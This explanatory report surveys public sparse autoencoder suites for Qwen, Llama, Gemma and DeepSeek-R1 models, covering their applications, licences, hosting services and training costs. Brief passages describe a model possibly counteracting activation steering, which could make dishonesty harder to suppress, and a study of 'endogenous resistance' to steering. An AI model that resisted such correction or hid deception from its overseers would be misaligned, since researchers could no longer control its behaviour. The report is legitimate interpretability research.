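*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each group covers every layer of its model, and together the groups contain 544 SAEs.

| Model | Type | Layers | Width and L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Base | 28 | 32K with 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 36 | 64K with 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Base | 24 | 32K with 50 or 100 |
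| Qwen3.5-9B | Base | 32 | 64K with 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Instruction-tuned | 64 | 80K with 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Base, MoE | 48 | 32K with 50; 128K with 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Base, MoE | 40 | 32K with 50; 128K with 100 |

The two MoE models are the main addition, since neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope covers an MoE model. "A3B" means the model uses about 3 billion parameters on each token. Its residual stream has only 2,048 dimensions, the same as the 1.7B model's, so an SAE for one of its layers need not be larger than one for the 1.7B model. However, the SAEs show only what is in the residual stream after each layer, not which of the parallel blocks put it there. In the SAEs for the MoE models, width and L0 also change together, so users cannot separate their effects.

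All the SAEs read the residual stream, and without sublayer SAEs or transcoders they are less useful for circuit tracing. Deng and colleagues trained them on Qwen's private pretraining text, using TopK with an extra loss that revives latents that have stopped firing. They also discarded activations of extreme size, which in the Qwen3 1.7B and 8B models appeared mostly at the first token of a text. Latents may therefore be unreliable at that position.

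Deng and colleagues report that almost no latents were dead by the end of training. They give no FVU, delta loss or readability scores, so the case for the suite depends on its applications.

### Finding toxic text with a few latents

In one application, Deng and colleagues tested whether a handful of latents can detect toxic text without a trained classifier. They used Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and a dataset in 13 languages, with about 5,000 examples per language, half of them toxic. They used 4,000 examples to choose latents and the other 1,000 for testing.

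A latent counts as firing on an example if it is active on any token. For each latent, the team calculated:

Δ = (share of toxic examples on which it fires) − (share of clean examples on which it fires)

They then selected up to ten latents with the highest Δ in a layer, and labelled a text toxic if any of them fired.

A latent that fires on 85% of toxic examples and 5% of clean ones has a Δ of 0.80. On 500 toxic and 500 clean examples, it would catch 425 toxic ones, miss 75 and raise 25 false alarms. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, here 2 × 425 / (2 × 425 + 75 + 25) = 0.89. On English text, the best layer of each Qwen model scored above 0.90. Selecting more than a few latents added little, since each extra latent can raise false alarms as well as catch more toxic text.

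Deng and colleagues chose the best layer using test scores, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. But the layer whose top latent had the highest Δ was usually the best or close to it, so users can pick a layer without test data. A tenth of the selection data was enough to reach about 99% of the performance.

Latents chosen on English text also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Latents chosen separately in each language overlapped most between closely related languages and in the middle layers. Latents transferred better in the larger model. Some of these latents therefore seem to represent toxicity across several languages, while others may depend on particular words.

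Deng and colleagues did not compare the method with a linear probe trained on the same examples, so the results show that the latents carry a usable signal, but not that an SAE finds it better than a method that needs less compute. The SAE does let users trace each decision to a latent and a token. The balanced test set makes the task easier than most real uses. If only 1% of 10,000 texts were toxic, the latent in the example above would flag 85 of the 100 toxic texts and wrongly flag 495 others.

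### Reducing unwanted language switching

Multilingual models occasionally slip into another language partway through a response. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses does little to prevent this because it never penalises the mistake directly. Deng and colleagues looked for latents much more active on one language than on all others. In five models, the value of the Chinese latent rose over the tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. Subtracting its direction just before the switch made switches less common, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect, so the latent helps to cause the switch.

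The team then added a penalty to fine-tuning, a method they call SASFT. For a Chinese latent s and a training text in another language j, the penalty on each token is:

ReLU(f_s(x) − α_j)

Here f_s(x) is the latent's value before the activation rule, and α_j is its usual value on language j. The penalty is zero unless f_s(x) exceeds α_j. Since α_j may be negative, a baseline of zero would miss some increases. If α_j is −2 and the latent rises to −0.5, the penalty is 1.5, but it would be zero with a baseline of zero.

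The table gives the percentage of responses with an unwanted switch after fine-tuning on the larger of two datasets (210,000 examples). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on scores for its own responses. Deng and colleagues do not explain how the penalty baseline works.

| Method | 1.7B: Chinese | 1.7B: Russian | 1.7B: Korean | 8B: Chinese | 8B: Russian | 8B: Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
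| Fine-tuning only | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| With GRPO | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| With penalty baseline | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| SASFT | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

SASFT clearly works best on the 1.7B model. On the 8B model, its advantage for Chinese is small, 0.66% against 0.70% for either alternative. The original table makes this advantage look larger because it lists GRPO's drop from 0.96% to 0.70% as a 14% reduction when it is 27%. With the smaller dataset, GRPO did slightly better than SASFT on Russian in the 8B model (0.06% against 0.07%), although Deng and colleagues write that SASFT consistently beats the baselines.

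SASFT had mixed effects on general ability. On the 8B model, it raised the score on a coding test by 2.4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered it by about 2 points on MMLU (a broad knowledge test) and 3 on HellaSwag (a test of common sense). For the rarer switches, the losses may outweigh the benefit.

### Two further uses

Deng and colleagues also tried to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly. They found latents that cause the repetition, but the same latents fire when a model repeats something for a good reason, such as restating answer choices, so suppressing them during training could have damaged normal behaviour. Instead, they steered the model to repeat itself and included these bad responses in reinforcement learning so that it learned to avoid them. This reduced repetition much more than ordinary reinforcement learning did in all three models tested. An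 earlier attempt to steer models towards good responses had failed because steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and risked making the text less fluent.

In another experiment, the team generated safety training examples aimed at latents that existing data had missed. Replacing 4,000 randomly generated safety examples with 4,000 of these raised safety accuracy from 72% to 77.75%. This score gives equal weight to harmful and harmless requests. The whole gain came from harmless requests, where wrongful refusals fell from 36% to 20.5%. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 20% to 24%.

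### Qwen-Scope's licence

Qwen's model cards list the licence as "other", under the name "qwen", and add their own conditions. These conditions forbid using interpretability tools for "non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" or to produce harmful content, including content that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission to use the SAEs, and the project owner has final authority to interpret them.

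Read literally, the first rule could stop a company from steering a model in a commercial product, even though the Qwen-Scope report promotes the SAEs as development tools. Academic research seems safe, but it would be safer for a business to get legal advice or ask Alibaba first. Llama Scope's licensing is much simpler. OpenMOSS's *Llama Scope* page lists it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use.

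### Smaller releases

Andy Arditi released SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight MoE model from OpenAI, in September 2025. According to Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page, they read the residual stream and have about 131,000 latents. They use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced in November 2025 that Arditi had also published SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, at seven layers each. The Llama SAEs are useful because Llama Scope covers only the base model.

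The releases on Neuronpedia include an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B from the non-profit EleutherAI. The company Goodfire has released SAEs for the same model and for Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia also lists SAEs by David Chanin and Bartosz Cywinski for the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo's training data as well as its parameters, so researchers can search the data for the text that gave rise to a latent.

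*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is the largest set released since May 2026. It is unofficial and covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model. Its developer trained each SAE on 110 million tokens of code, to select features for training a small model that speeds up the large one by drafting its output. Checkpoints saved after 50 million tokens work better on the model's written reasoning, with a loss of 8.5% on the developer's measure, compared with 16% for the final SAEs. The further training on code seems to have made the SAEs worse at other text, so the suite is a poor choice for general research.

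Other recent releases are smaller. *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, from July 2026, is a single SAE for one layer of Qwen3-8B, trained on about 100 million tokens. New SAEs appeared in the headlines of Neuronpedia's May and June updates, but later headlines on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, up to November, are about other interpretability tools.

### Why the suites are hard to compare

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope |
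|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | Residual stream |
| Transcoders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training text | Private pretraining mix; chats for instruction-tuned models | SlimPajama (public) | Private pretraining mix |
| Activation rule | JumpReLU, one threshold per latent | TopK in training, then one threshold per SAE | TopK |
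| L0 | Targets of 10 and 100 at every layer | 50 on average | Exactly 50 or 100 |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 | Apache 2.0 | Qwen licence with limits on use |

If a researcher finds a clear latent for deception in a Gemma model but not in a Qwen model, the Qwen model may not represent deception in the same way. The Qwen SAE may also have been trained on too little relevant text, have too few latents to give deception its own, or spread it over several latents that look unrelated. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart using the published suites, because both the model and the SAE differ between them.

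Published scores are also hard to compare. Llama Scope's explained variance uses a different formula from fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and Qwen-Scope includes neither measure. Each team also tests on text similar to its own training data, so a suite could score better just because its training text was more uniform.

Delta loss is also hard to compare across model families because it is an average per token, and different families split text differently. Suppose a passage is 1,000 tokens long for one model and 1,250 for another, and each model's SAE raises the loss by 0.1 per token. The total increase is 100 for the first model and 125 for the second, although their reported scores are identical.

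A fair comparison of SAE methods would keep the model fixed. Llama 3.1 8B is a good candidate, since Fudan and EleutherAI have both released SAEs for it. Researchers could run both sets on the same text, at the same site and a similar L0, and calculate every score with the same formula. To compare models instead, they would have to train SAEs for each one with the same method and text.

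## What was released for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1?

The suites from Google, Fudan and Alibaba cover models with up to 35 billion parameters. Goodfire, a company that builds and sells interpretability tools, has published SAEs for two larger models, though only for one layer of each. It released one SAE for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, in January 2025, and two for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in April 2025. Goodfire also ran a hosted service called Ember that let people use the Llama SAEs without owning the hardware to run the model.

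### The SAE for Llama 3.3 70B

Goodfire trained this SAE on the residual stream at layer 50 of the model's 80 layers. Its L0 is 121, slightly above the 100 that Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat as the limit for a reasonably sparse SAE. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* also introduced an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on layer 19 and with an L0 of 91. The announcement mentions tests of fidelity and steering but gives no results other than L0, so these SAEs are hard to compare with those in the larger suites.

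The model card doesn't give the width either, but the file size gives a close estimate. Each latent has a row in the encoder and a column in the decoder, each with one number per dimension of the model's activations. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture, has 8,192 dimensions, according to *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025). At four bytes per number, one latent takes up 2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536 bytes. The file on the page for Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is 4.3 GB, enough for about 65,600 latents, so the width is almost certainly 65,536, eight times the number of dimensions. Neuronpedia has a page for latent number 65,498 of this SAE, which is consistent with that width. Google's wider SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model, have about the same number of latents.

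Users of the SAE have to accept the Llama 3.3 Community License, Meta's licence for the model. It is more restrictive than the standard licences on Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. In practice, the SAE's licence adds few restrictions, because anyone running the model has already accepted the same terms.

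Goodfire trained both Llama SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. It chose this dataset while working on an older model, because SAEs trained on web text had interesting latents that were less useful in chats (*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*). Goodfire suspects that many of the latents that shape a chat model's behaviour are active on the special markers that structure a conversation, which web text lacks.

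Mixing chats with web text didn't solve the problem. It produced more varied latents, but more of them were dead or nearly dead, and the rest seemed less suitable for steering. Goodfire conjectures that a latent becomes readable before it becomes good for steering. If so, spreading the same amount of training over more concepts would leave many latents readable but undertrained. Goodfire had not tested this when the post appeared, and its judgement about steering was an impression rather than a measurement.

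The older SAE used ReLU and an L1 penalty, and Goodfire says it used broadly the same method for the 70B model. The company had avoided TopK and JumpReLU because both seemed to produce some latents that fire very often. Google DeepMind later addressed this problem with an extra penalty in Gemma Scope 2.

### What the latents represent

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, from December 2024, places the latents on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. The clusters cover a wide range of topics for an SAE trained only on chats, including cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, and the sounds and letters of words. One cluster covers several ways of handling names, such as placeholders, citations and name prefixes. Some latents represent fine distinctions between types of behaviour, but Goodfire had not checked whether steering with them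 produced different effects.

Latents for chat formatting and for stock phrases, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, are mostly separate from the other latents. One possible reason is that activations on special tokens are often very large, so the latents for those tokens may be unusually large too. Another is that the model and the SAE have both memorised text that appears in every conversation.

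Goodfire also tested steering by asking the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a latent for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate expressions appeared. At around 0.5, the style changed completely. At 0.6, most of the facts were still correct, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1.0, many were wrong, and the model gave some quantities in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false.

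Claude scored the responses from 0 to 100 and still gave the last one a high score. Goodfire had asked it only whether the response was coherent and sounded like a pirate. A high steering score is therefore weak evidence that the model's other abilities are undamaged, unless those are measured separately. The tests behind the January release, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated coherence and relevance for behaviours such as melancholy and anxiety, could have the same weakness.

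In the method Goodfire described for its earlier SAE, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct is added back after the change, so the loss of accuracy does not come from replacing the model's activations with an imperfect copy. In the first section's example, x is (−0.8, −1.9, 1.0) and the reconstruction misses it by (0.4, −0.3, 0). Raising latent 4 from 2 to 5 turns the reconstruction into (−3.0, −4.0, 1.0), and adding the error back gives (−2.6, −4.3, 1.0), which differs from x only along latent 4's direction. It is not known why such a change would make a model fail to recall a fact such as the size of a galaxy.

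### Steering or classification?

Goodfire found that steering works better with narrower, sparser SAEs near the middle of a model. For classification, it expects wider SAEs to do better, at an early or late layer depending on the task. Feature splitting probably explains the difference in width. If a wide SAE has separate latents for ten kinds of formal writing, a classifier can use all ten, but turning up one of them may produce only a narrow kind of formality.

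This matters more when a release has only one SAE, because users can't switch to another width or layer. Goodfire suggested that crosscoders and Matryoshka training might resolve the conflict. Gemma Scope 2 now includes both, though for smaller models.

In experiments on the older Llama 3 8B, some latents had little or no effect when steered, even though very similar ones worked well. Users of the 70B SAE should expect the same. Goodfire guesses that the model builds up some concepts over several layers, including layers after the SAE, so changing one layer affects only part of the concept.

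The SAE also had "echo" latents, which fire on nearly the same text as one another. An L1 penalty doesn't prevent these, since two latents at a strength of 0.5 add as much to the penalty as one at 1.0. Turning up a single echo was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing it often required turning down several. If a model still deceives after a researcher turns off one deception latent, that latent may be irrelevant or may have an echo.

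### The latents that Goodfire removed

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains real conversations, some of them unpleasant, and the SAEs learned latents for their content. Most of the harmful latents related to graphic descriptions of crime. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents from the 70B SAE and 30% from the 8B SAE before release. These figures include dead latents as well as harmful ones, so they do not show how many latents Goodfire considered harmful, or whether the 8B SAE had a larger share of them.

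The 3.5% removed from the 70B SAE is about 2,300 latents. The file is still large enough for all 65,536, and Neuronpedia's numbering runs almost that high, which suggests that Goodfire blanked the removed latents instead of deleting them. Either way, the public SAE is poorly suited to studying how the model represents violence or crime, because a researcher who finds no latent for such a concept can't tell whether the SAE never learned one or Goodfire removed it.

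Goodfire thought releasing the SAEs had little effect on risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the underlying models were not capable enough. It accepted that some research needs the full dictionary. It offered the removed latents to safety researchers who applied by email, and assessed each request.

### The two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents the first public SAEs for DeepSeek-R1 itself, though OpenMOSS had already covered an 8B model trained to write out its reasoning like R1. There are two SAEs, both trained on activations from layer 37. For the general reasoning SAE, Goodfire ran R1 on its own public dataset of about 27,000 entries. The mathematics SAE uses OpenR1-Math, a large collection of worked problems. The general SAE has latents for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where the model abandons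 one approach and tries another.

According to Goodfire, the file first uploaded for the general SAE, which it calls the "logic" SAE, was the wrong one, and the correct file replaced it on 17 April 2025. Anyone who downloaded the SAE before then should check their copy, because results from the earlier file would be invalid. The file name would not show which version a study used.

Few independent researchers can run a model of this size, so Goodfire also published databases of the text that most strongly activates each latent. Someone with a laptop can use these to read a latent's examples and propose a label. They can also search for latents whose examples share a theme, such as checking arithmetic, and compare the general dictionary with the mathematical one.

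The databases don't show how a latent responds to new text or what happens when someone steers with it. Like Llama Scope's readability checks, they cover only the strongest activations. OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4 latents had similar limits, but R1's parameters and SAEs, unlike GPT-4's, are public, so a group with enough hardware can test ideas that others formed from the databases.

### Two early observations about steering R1

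While steering R1, Goodfire noticed two things it had not seen in other models. It presented both as early findings and had not systematically investigated how often they occur or what causes them.

Goodfire usually steers from the first token of a response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only if it began after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". For example, when R1 was asked "What is 1024 times 2?", turning up a latent for division after such an opening made it divide instead of multiply.

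Goodfire's explanation is that R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt. More than 95% of its English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,", so the word carries almost no information about the particular question. Two other observations support this explanation. Attention sinks, which are tokens with unusually strong activations, normally appear at the very start of a response, but in R1 they also appeared towards the end of the opening phrase. The active latents also changed markedly from the prompt (including the opening) to the reasoning, and again from the reasoning to the final answer.

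This explains why steering during the opening would have little effect on it. It is less clear why steering that begins there and continues should still fail once the real reasoning starts. Whatever the cause, a test that steers every model from the first token would make R1's latents look less effective than they are.

The second observation is that, with some R1 latents, the steered behaviour appeared and then disappeared as the steering strength increased, leaving the model behaving as it had without steering. The output became incoherent only at still higher strengths. In an ordinary model, by contrast, increasing the strength of a latent for dogs makes the output more and more about dogs until it stops making sense. Goodfire's example for R1 uses the question "What is the meaning of life?" and a latent labelled "Answer Quickly", which shortens the model's reasoning within a limited range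 of strengths.

Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 detects when its activations are in a confused state and corrects itself. Reasoning models often backtrack when an approach isn't working, and their training may have made them more sensitive to such states. If that is right, it could be harder to suppress dishonesty in these models by steering, because they might counteract the steering.

There is little evidence for this. The announcement does not report how many latents or prompts showed the effect, and the contrast with other models is based on Goodfire's general experience with them. DeepSeek-V3 would be a better comparison because it has the same architecture as R1 but less training in reasoning.

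Later work makes it doubtful that only reasoning models recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B explicitly corrected itself and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses. It corrected itself even more often when it was not steered but was given the start of an off-topic answer, so reading off-topic text in its own response was enough to trigger a correction. But these recoveries happened partway through a response at moderate steering strengths, so they may not have the same cause as R1's return to normal at high strengths.

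### Ember, 2024 to 2026

Ember grew out of a chat interface for Llama 3 8B that Goodfire put online in September 2024. Goodfire launched the full service on 23 December 2024, about three weeks before it released the SAEs. Users could send text to Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B on Goodfire's computers, see which latents were active, and change their strengths. They could also search for latents that differed between two sets of conversations. A tool called Auto Steer took a short description of a behaviour and chose the latents and strengths to produce it.

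Goodfire built several demonstrations on the service. In one, a decision tree classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy using just three latents from the 8B model, which Goodfire had labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". That accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline on the same data, but the classifier is easy to inspect. Another demonstration increased the activation of a refusal latent only when the prompt looked like a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the model's safety training. Goodfire reported that this made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance.

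The service attracted researchers who could not run a 70B model. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes steering experiments run through it. But Goodfire was already shifting its focus. In April 2025 it described the Llama service as an early demonstration of a broader platform, and by February 2026 it had withdrawn both the interface and the API that let other programs use the service.

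Goodfire's current product is Silico, a platform on which an AI agent plans and runs interpretability experiments. Companies pay $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, and Goodfire plans special prices and grants for safety researchers. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes the company's work on larger models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. But in September 2026, the newest language-model SAE that Goodfire listed for download was for gpt-oss-20b, made for a hackathon and last updated in August 2025.

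### What survived the end of the service

The SAEs and the R1 data were still available for download in September 2026, so the latent numbers in papers from 2025 still apply, and anyone who can run the model can check when a latent fires or steer with it.

The download for Goodfire's 70B SAE contains only numbers, and the model card directs users to Ember for the latents' labels. If a study selected every latent that Ember had labelled as deceptive, other researchers can repeat the experiment only if the paper lists those latents by index number. New labels would probably give a different selection, because they depend on the examples, the instructions and the language model used to write them.

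Ember's search tools are also gone. McKenzie and colleagues used one to find 26 latents linked to self-correction. Another group can still turn off those latents and measure the effect, but to repeat the search it would have to write its own tool, which might rank latents differently. Steering strengths reported only in Ember's units are also hard to reproduce, because the same number may produce a different change to the activations in other software.

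Because the weights were public, Neuronpedia could replace much of the service. In November 2025, three months before Goodfire's notice, it began hosting Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE. It generated new labels and example pages for the latents, and added steering on 22 November. At launch, one request could contain up to four prompts of 256 tokens each, enough for exploring latents but awkward for studying long conversations. In 2026, Goodfire's SAE was still the only one on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page.

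Neuronpedia is also a hosted service and could close as Ember did. However, anyone can download its labels and example pages, so another group could host the SAE without having to recreate them.

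## How much does a suite cost to train, and how much does a download save?

At late-2026 rental prices, an outside group would pay at least $120,000 for the computation behind the first Gemma Scope. Saving activations to disk, as Google DeepMind did, would add about $420,000 for each month the group kept them all. But one SAE for one layer of a small model can cost less than $10 in computation, so how much a download saves depends mostly on how many layers a project needs.

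### How to estimate the cost

To make a suite, a team runs the language model over a large body of text, saves the activations, trains SAEs on them, repeats the training with other settings, and labels the latents. Researchers call the first two steps activation harvesting.

Two rules of thumb are enough to estimate most of the computation. Running a network takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

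The dollar figures below assume Nvidia H100 GPUs at $2.74 an hour, the rate for completed rentals in mid-October 2026 according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Using the median advertised price of $3.53 would raise every compute cost by 29%. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The estimates assume 40% of that, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Lieberum and colleagues reached about 51% of the maximum on TPUs, Google's AI chips, so 40% allows for less carefully tuned code.

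### One site in Gemma 2 9B

Most SAEs in the first suite saw 8 billion tokens. At a typical site in Gemma 2 9B, each token gives 3,584 numbers, which DeepMind stored at four bytes each:

8 × 10^9 tokens × 3,584 dimensions × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

That is a little over 100 TiB (a tebibyte, or TiB, is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage at about two cents per GiB per month, so storing the data for one site costs about $2,100 a month.

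An SAE with 131,000 latents has an encoder and a decoder of equal size, for a total of 2 × 131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 0.94 billion parameters. Training it takes:

6 × 0.94 × 10^9 parameters × 8 × 10^9 tokens ≈ 4.5 × 10^19 operations

Training the SAE would take about 31 hours on one H100 and cost $86. DeepMind's own timing is consistent with this estimate. Eight TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, so 8 billion tokens would take them about a day. The choice of chip affects the cost more than the exact utilisation does. At the hourly prices in Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* and the same 40% utilisation, the SAE would cost about $92 on Google's Trillium chips and $290 on the older v5p.

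Running Gemma 2 9B over the same text takes 2 × 9.2 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 operations, or about $280. That is about three times the $86 it costs to train a single SAE on the activations, although a group that needs only a middle layer can stop the model there and save about half of the $280. One run can supply activations for all 126 sites, so with one SAE of this width at each site, training costs about $10,800 and running the model still costs $280.

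### The whole suite

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. A fifth of that is 6.3 × 10^22, or about 44,000 hours on an H100.

| Item | Quantity | Cost at 2026 public prices |
|---|---|---|
| Running the three Gemma 2 models once | About 8 × 10^20 operations | $1,500 |
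| Storing the activations | About 20 PiB (20,480 TiB) | $420,000 a month |
| Training one SAE for each of the 408 places in the grids | About 7 × 10^21 operations | $14,000 |
| All reported computation, including sweeps and wider SAEs | More than 6.3 × 10^22 operations | At least $120,000 |
| Labelling one set of latents | 30 million latents | $6,000 |
| Testing every label | 30 million latents | $117,000 |

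The $120,000 includes the $14,000 in the row above it, and most of the difference comes from training more versions of the same SAEs. DeepMind released about five for each place in the grids, each with a different value of the sparsity coefficient λ, which raises the $14,000 to about $70,000. Rescaling the activations at each site let the team use one learning rate for all of its training runs and vary only λ. Tuning every setting at every site would have required a larger sweep.

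The SAEs with a million latents are the other large expense. DeepMind trained them on 16 billion tokens, twice the usual amount, and they have up to 7.5 billion parameters each. Training one at each of their six locations costs about $6,800, roughly half as much as training all 408 SAEs in the grids once. If DeepMind also made about five versions of each, these SAEs and the grids account for most of the reported total.

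### Is it worth storing the activations?

At list prices, storage exceeds all the other costs if a group keeps the full 20 PiB for more than about nine days. Lieberum and colleagues, however, calculated that at their own costs, storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. For one site in Gemma 2 9B at public prices, a month of storage costs $2,100 and running the model again costs $280, so storing the activations costs seven to eight times as much as regenerating them.

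The most likely explanation is that Google pays far less than its list price to store data on its own hard drives. It may also have harvested activations at less than the 40% efficiency assumed here. A group that rents its hardware would need to redo the calculation before making the same decision.

Storing activations on disk lets a team train an SAE, look at the result and train another with a different λ without running the language model again, an advantage this comparison leaves out. Lieberum and colleagues valued this, but they acknowledge that generating activations during training makes more sense when disk space is short or the settings are known in advance.

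Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed also requires reading more than 1 GiB of stored data per second from disk, and training several at once multiplies the load. DeepMind built a system of servers that read each site's data once and passed it to all the SAEs being trained on that site. A group that copied the method would have to build something similar, and none of these estimates include that engineering time.

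The alternative is to train on activations as the model produces them and then discard them. With one SAE at each of the 126 sites, the parameters and optimiser state take up about 15 GB per SAE, or 1.9 TB in total. About 32 H100s could hold this along with the language model. Repeating the run for five values of λ would add about $1,100 for running the language model, much less than a week of storage. SAE training is then by far the largest expense for a group that knows which settings it wants.

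### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2 and trained more than a trillion parameters. Storing that much data would cost about $2 million a month at Google Cloud's list price.

The parameter total is a loose lower bound. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and its activations have 5,376 dimensions at most sites. The wider SAEs at every layer, with 262,000 latents and two target values of L0, have nearly a trillion parameters for the base version of this model alone. Training them would cost about $88,000 if each saw 8 billion tokens, as most SAEs in the first suite did. The other nine models, the transcoders and the multi-layer models would add to that. Starting the chat SAEs from the base SAEs, and the multi-layer models from single-layer ones, would have limited the added cost.

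### What a small group can train

Suppose a research group wants one SAE with 16,000 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and trains it on 500 million tokens without storing activations. Running the full model takes 2.6 × 10^18 operations, and training the SAE takes less than a tenth as many. Together they take about two hours on an H100, which costs about $5. Even if the code ran ten times slower than assumed, it would cost around $50.

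Hobbyists have been training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at this scale for some time. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* describes an SAE with about 25,000 latents, trained on 300 million activations from GPT-2 small. Training took 26 minutes on one cloud machine, not counting the time to generate the activations. Such training had typically taken three to four hours and more GPU power. The project stored its activations, which at four bytes per number would take up less than a terabyte and cost $17 a month to keep.

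Free software makes it easy to train SAEs without storing activations on disk. The library described in EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* computes activations during training, but every new setting requires running the language model again. One of its examples trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, with at most 48 GB of memory on each. Eight L40S cards, which have 48 GB each, rent for about $8 an hour at the rate in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026).

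| Project | Running the model | Training SAEs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one site, 16K latents, 500 million tokens | $5 | Under $1 | About $5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one site, 131K latents, 8 billion tokens | $280 | $86 | About $370 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all 126 sites, 131K latents, 8 billion tokens | $280 | $10,800 | About $11,100 |

For the first project, a download saves a few dollars and perhaps some days of setup and debugging. The group might reasonably train its own SAE if it wants one suited to medical text, for example, or to a chat model that no suite covers. The third project is what someone tracing circuits through Gemma 2 9B would need. A download saves that person at least $11,000, and much more if the first training run goes wrong or the chosen sparsity proves unsuitable. Few academic or personal budgets could cover that for a single study, so the full suites make this kind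 of work affordable.

### Labelling the latents

A newly trained SAE has no labels for its latents, and researchers usually have a language model write them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) show Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short passages in which a latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask it what the passages have in common. They put the cost at $200 per million latents.

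Testing the labels costs much more than writing them. A detection test, which DeepMind ran on Gemma Scope 2, checks whether a language model can use a label to pick out the passages where the latent fires. A fuzzing test marks some tokens in each passage and checks whether the model can tell if the marks are in the right places. Paulo and colleagues estimated that, with 100 passages per latent, detection costs $5,880 per million latents and fuzzing costs $6,760, so running both costs about 60 times as much as writing the labels.

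Prices have changed since then. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens in October 2026. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI measured 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per label, which would cost $111 per million labels at Luna's prices. Paulo and colleagues use 1,280 tokens of passages per label, plus instructions, so $150 to $200 is a safer estimate for their method.

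| Per million latents | Input and output tokens per latent | 2024 estimate, Llama 70B | GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | At least 1,280 and about 30 | $200 | $150 to $200 |
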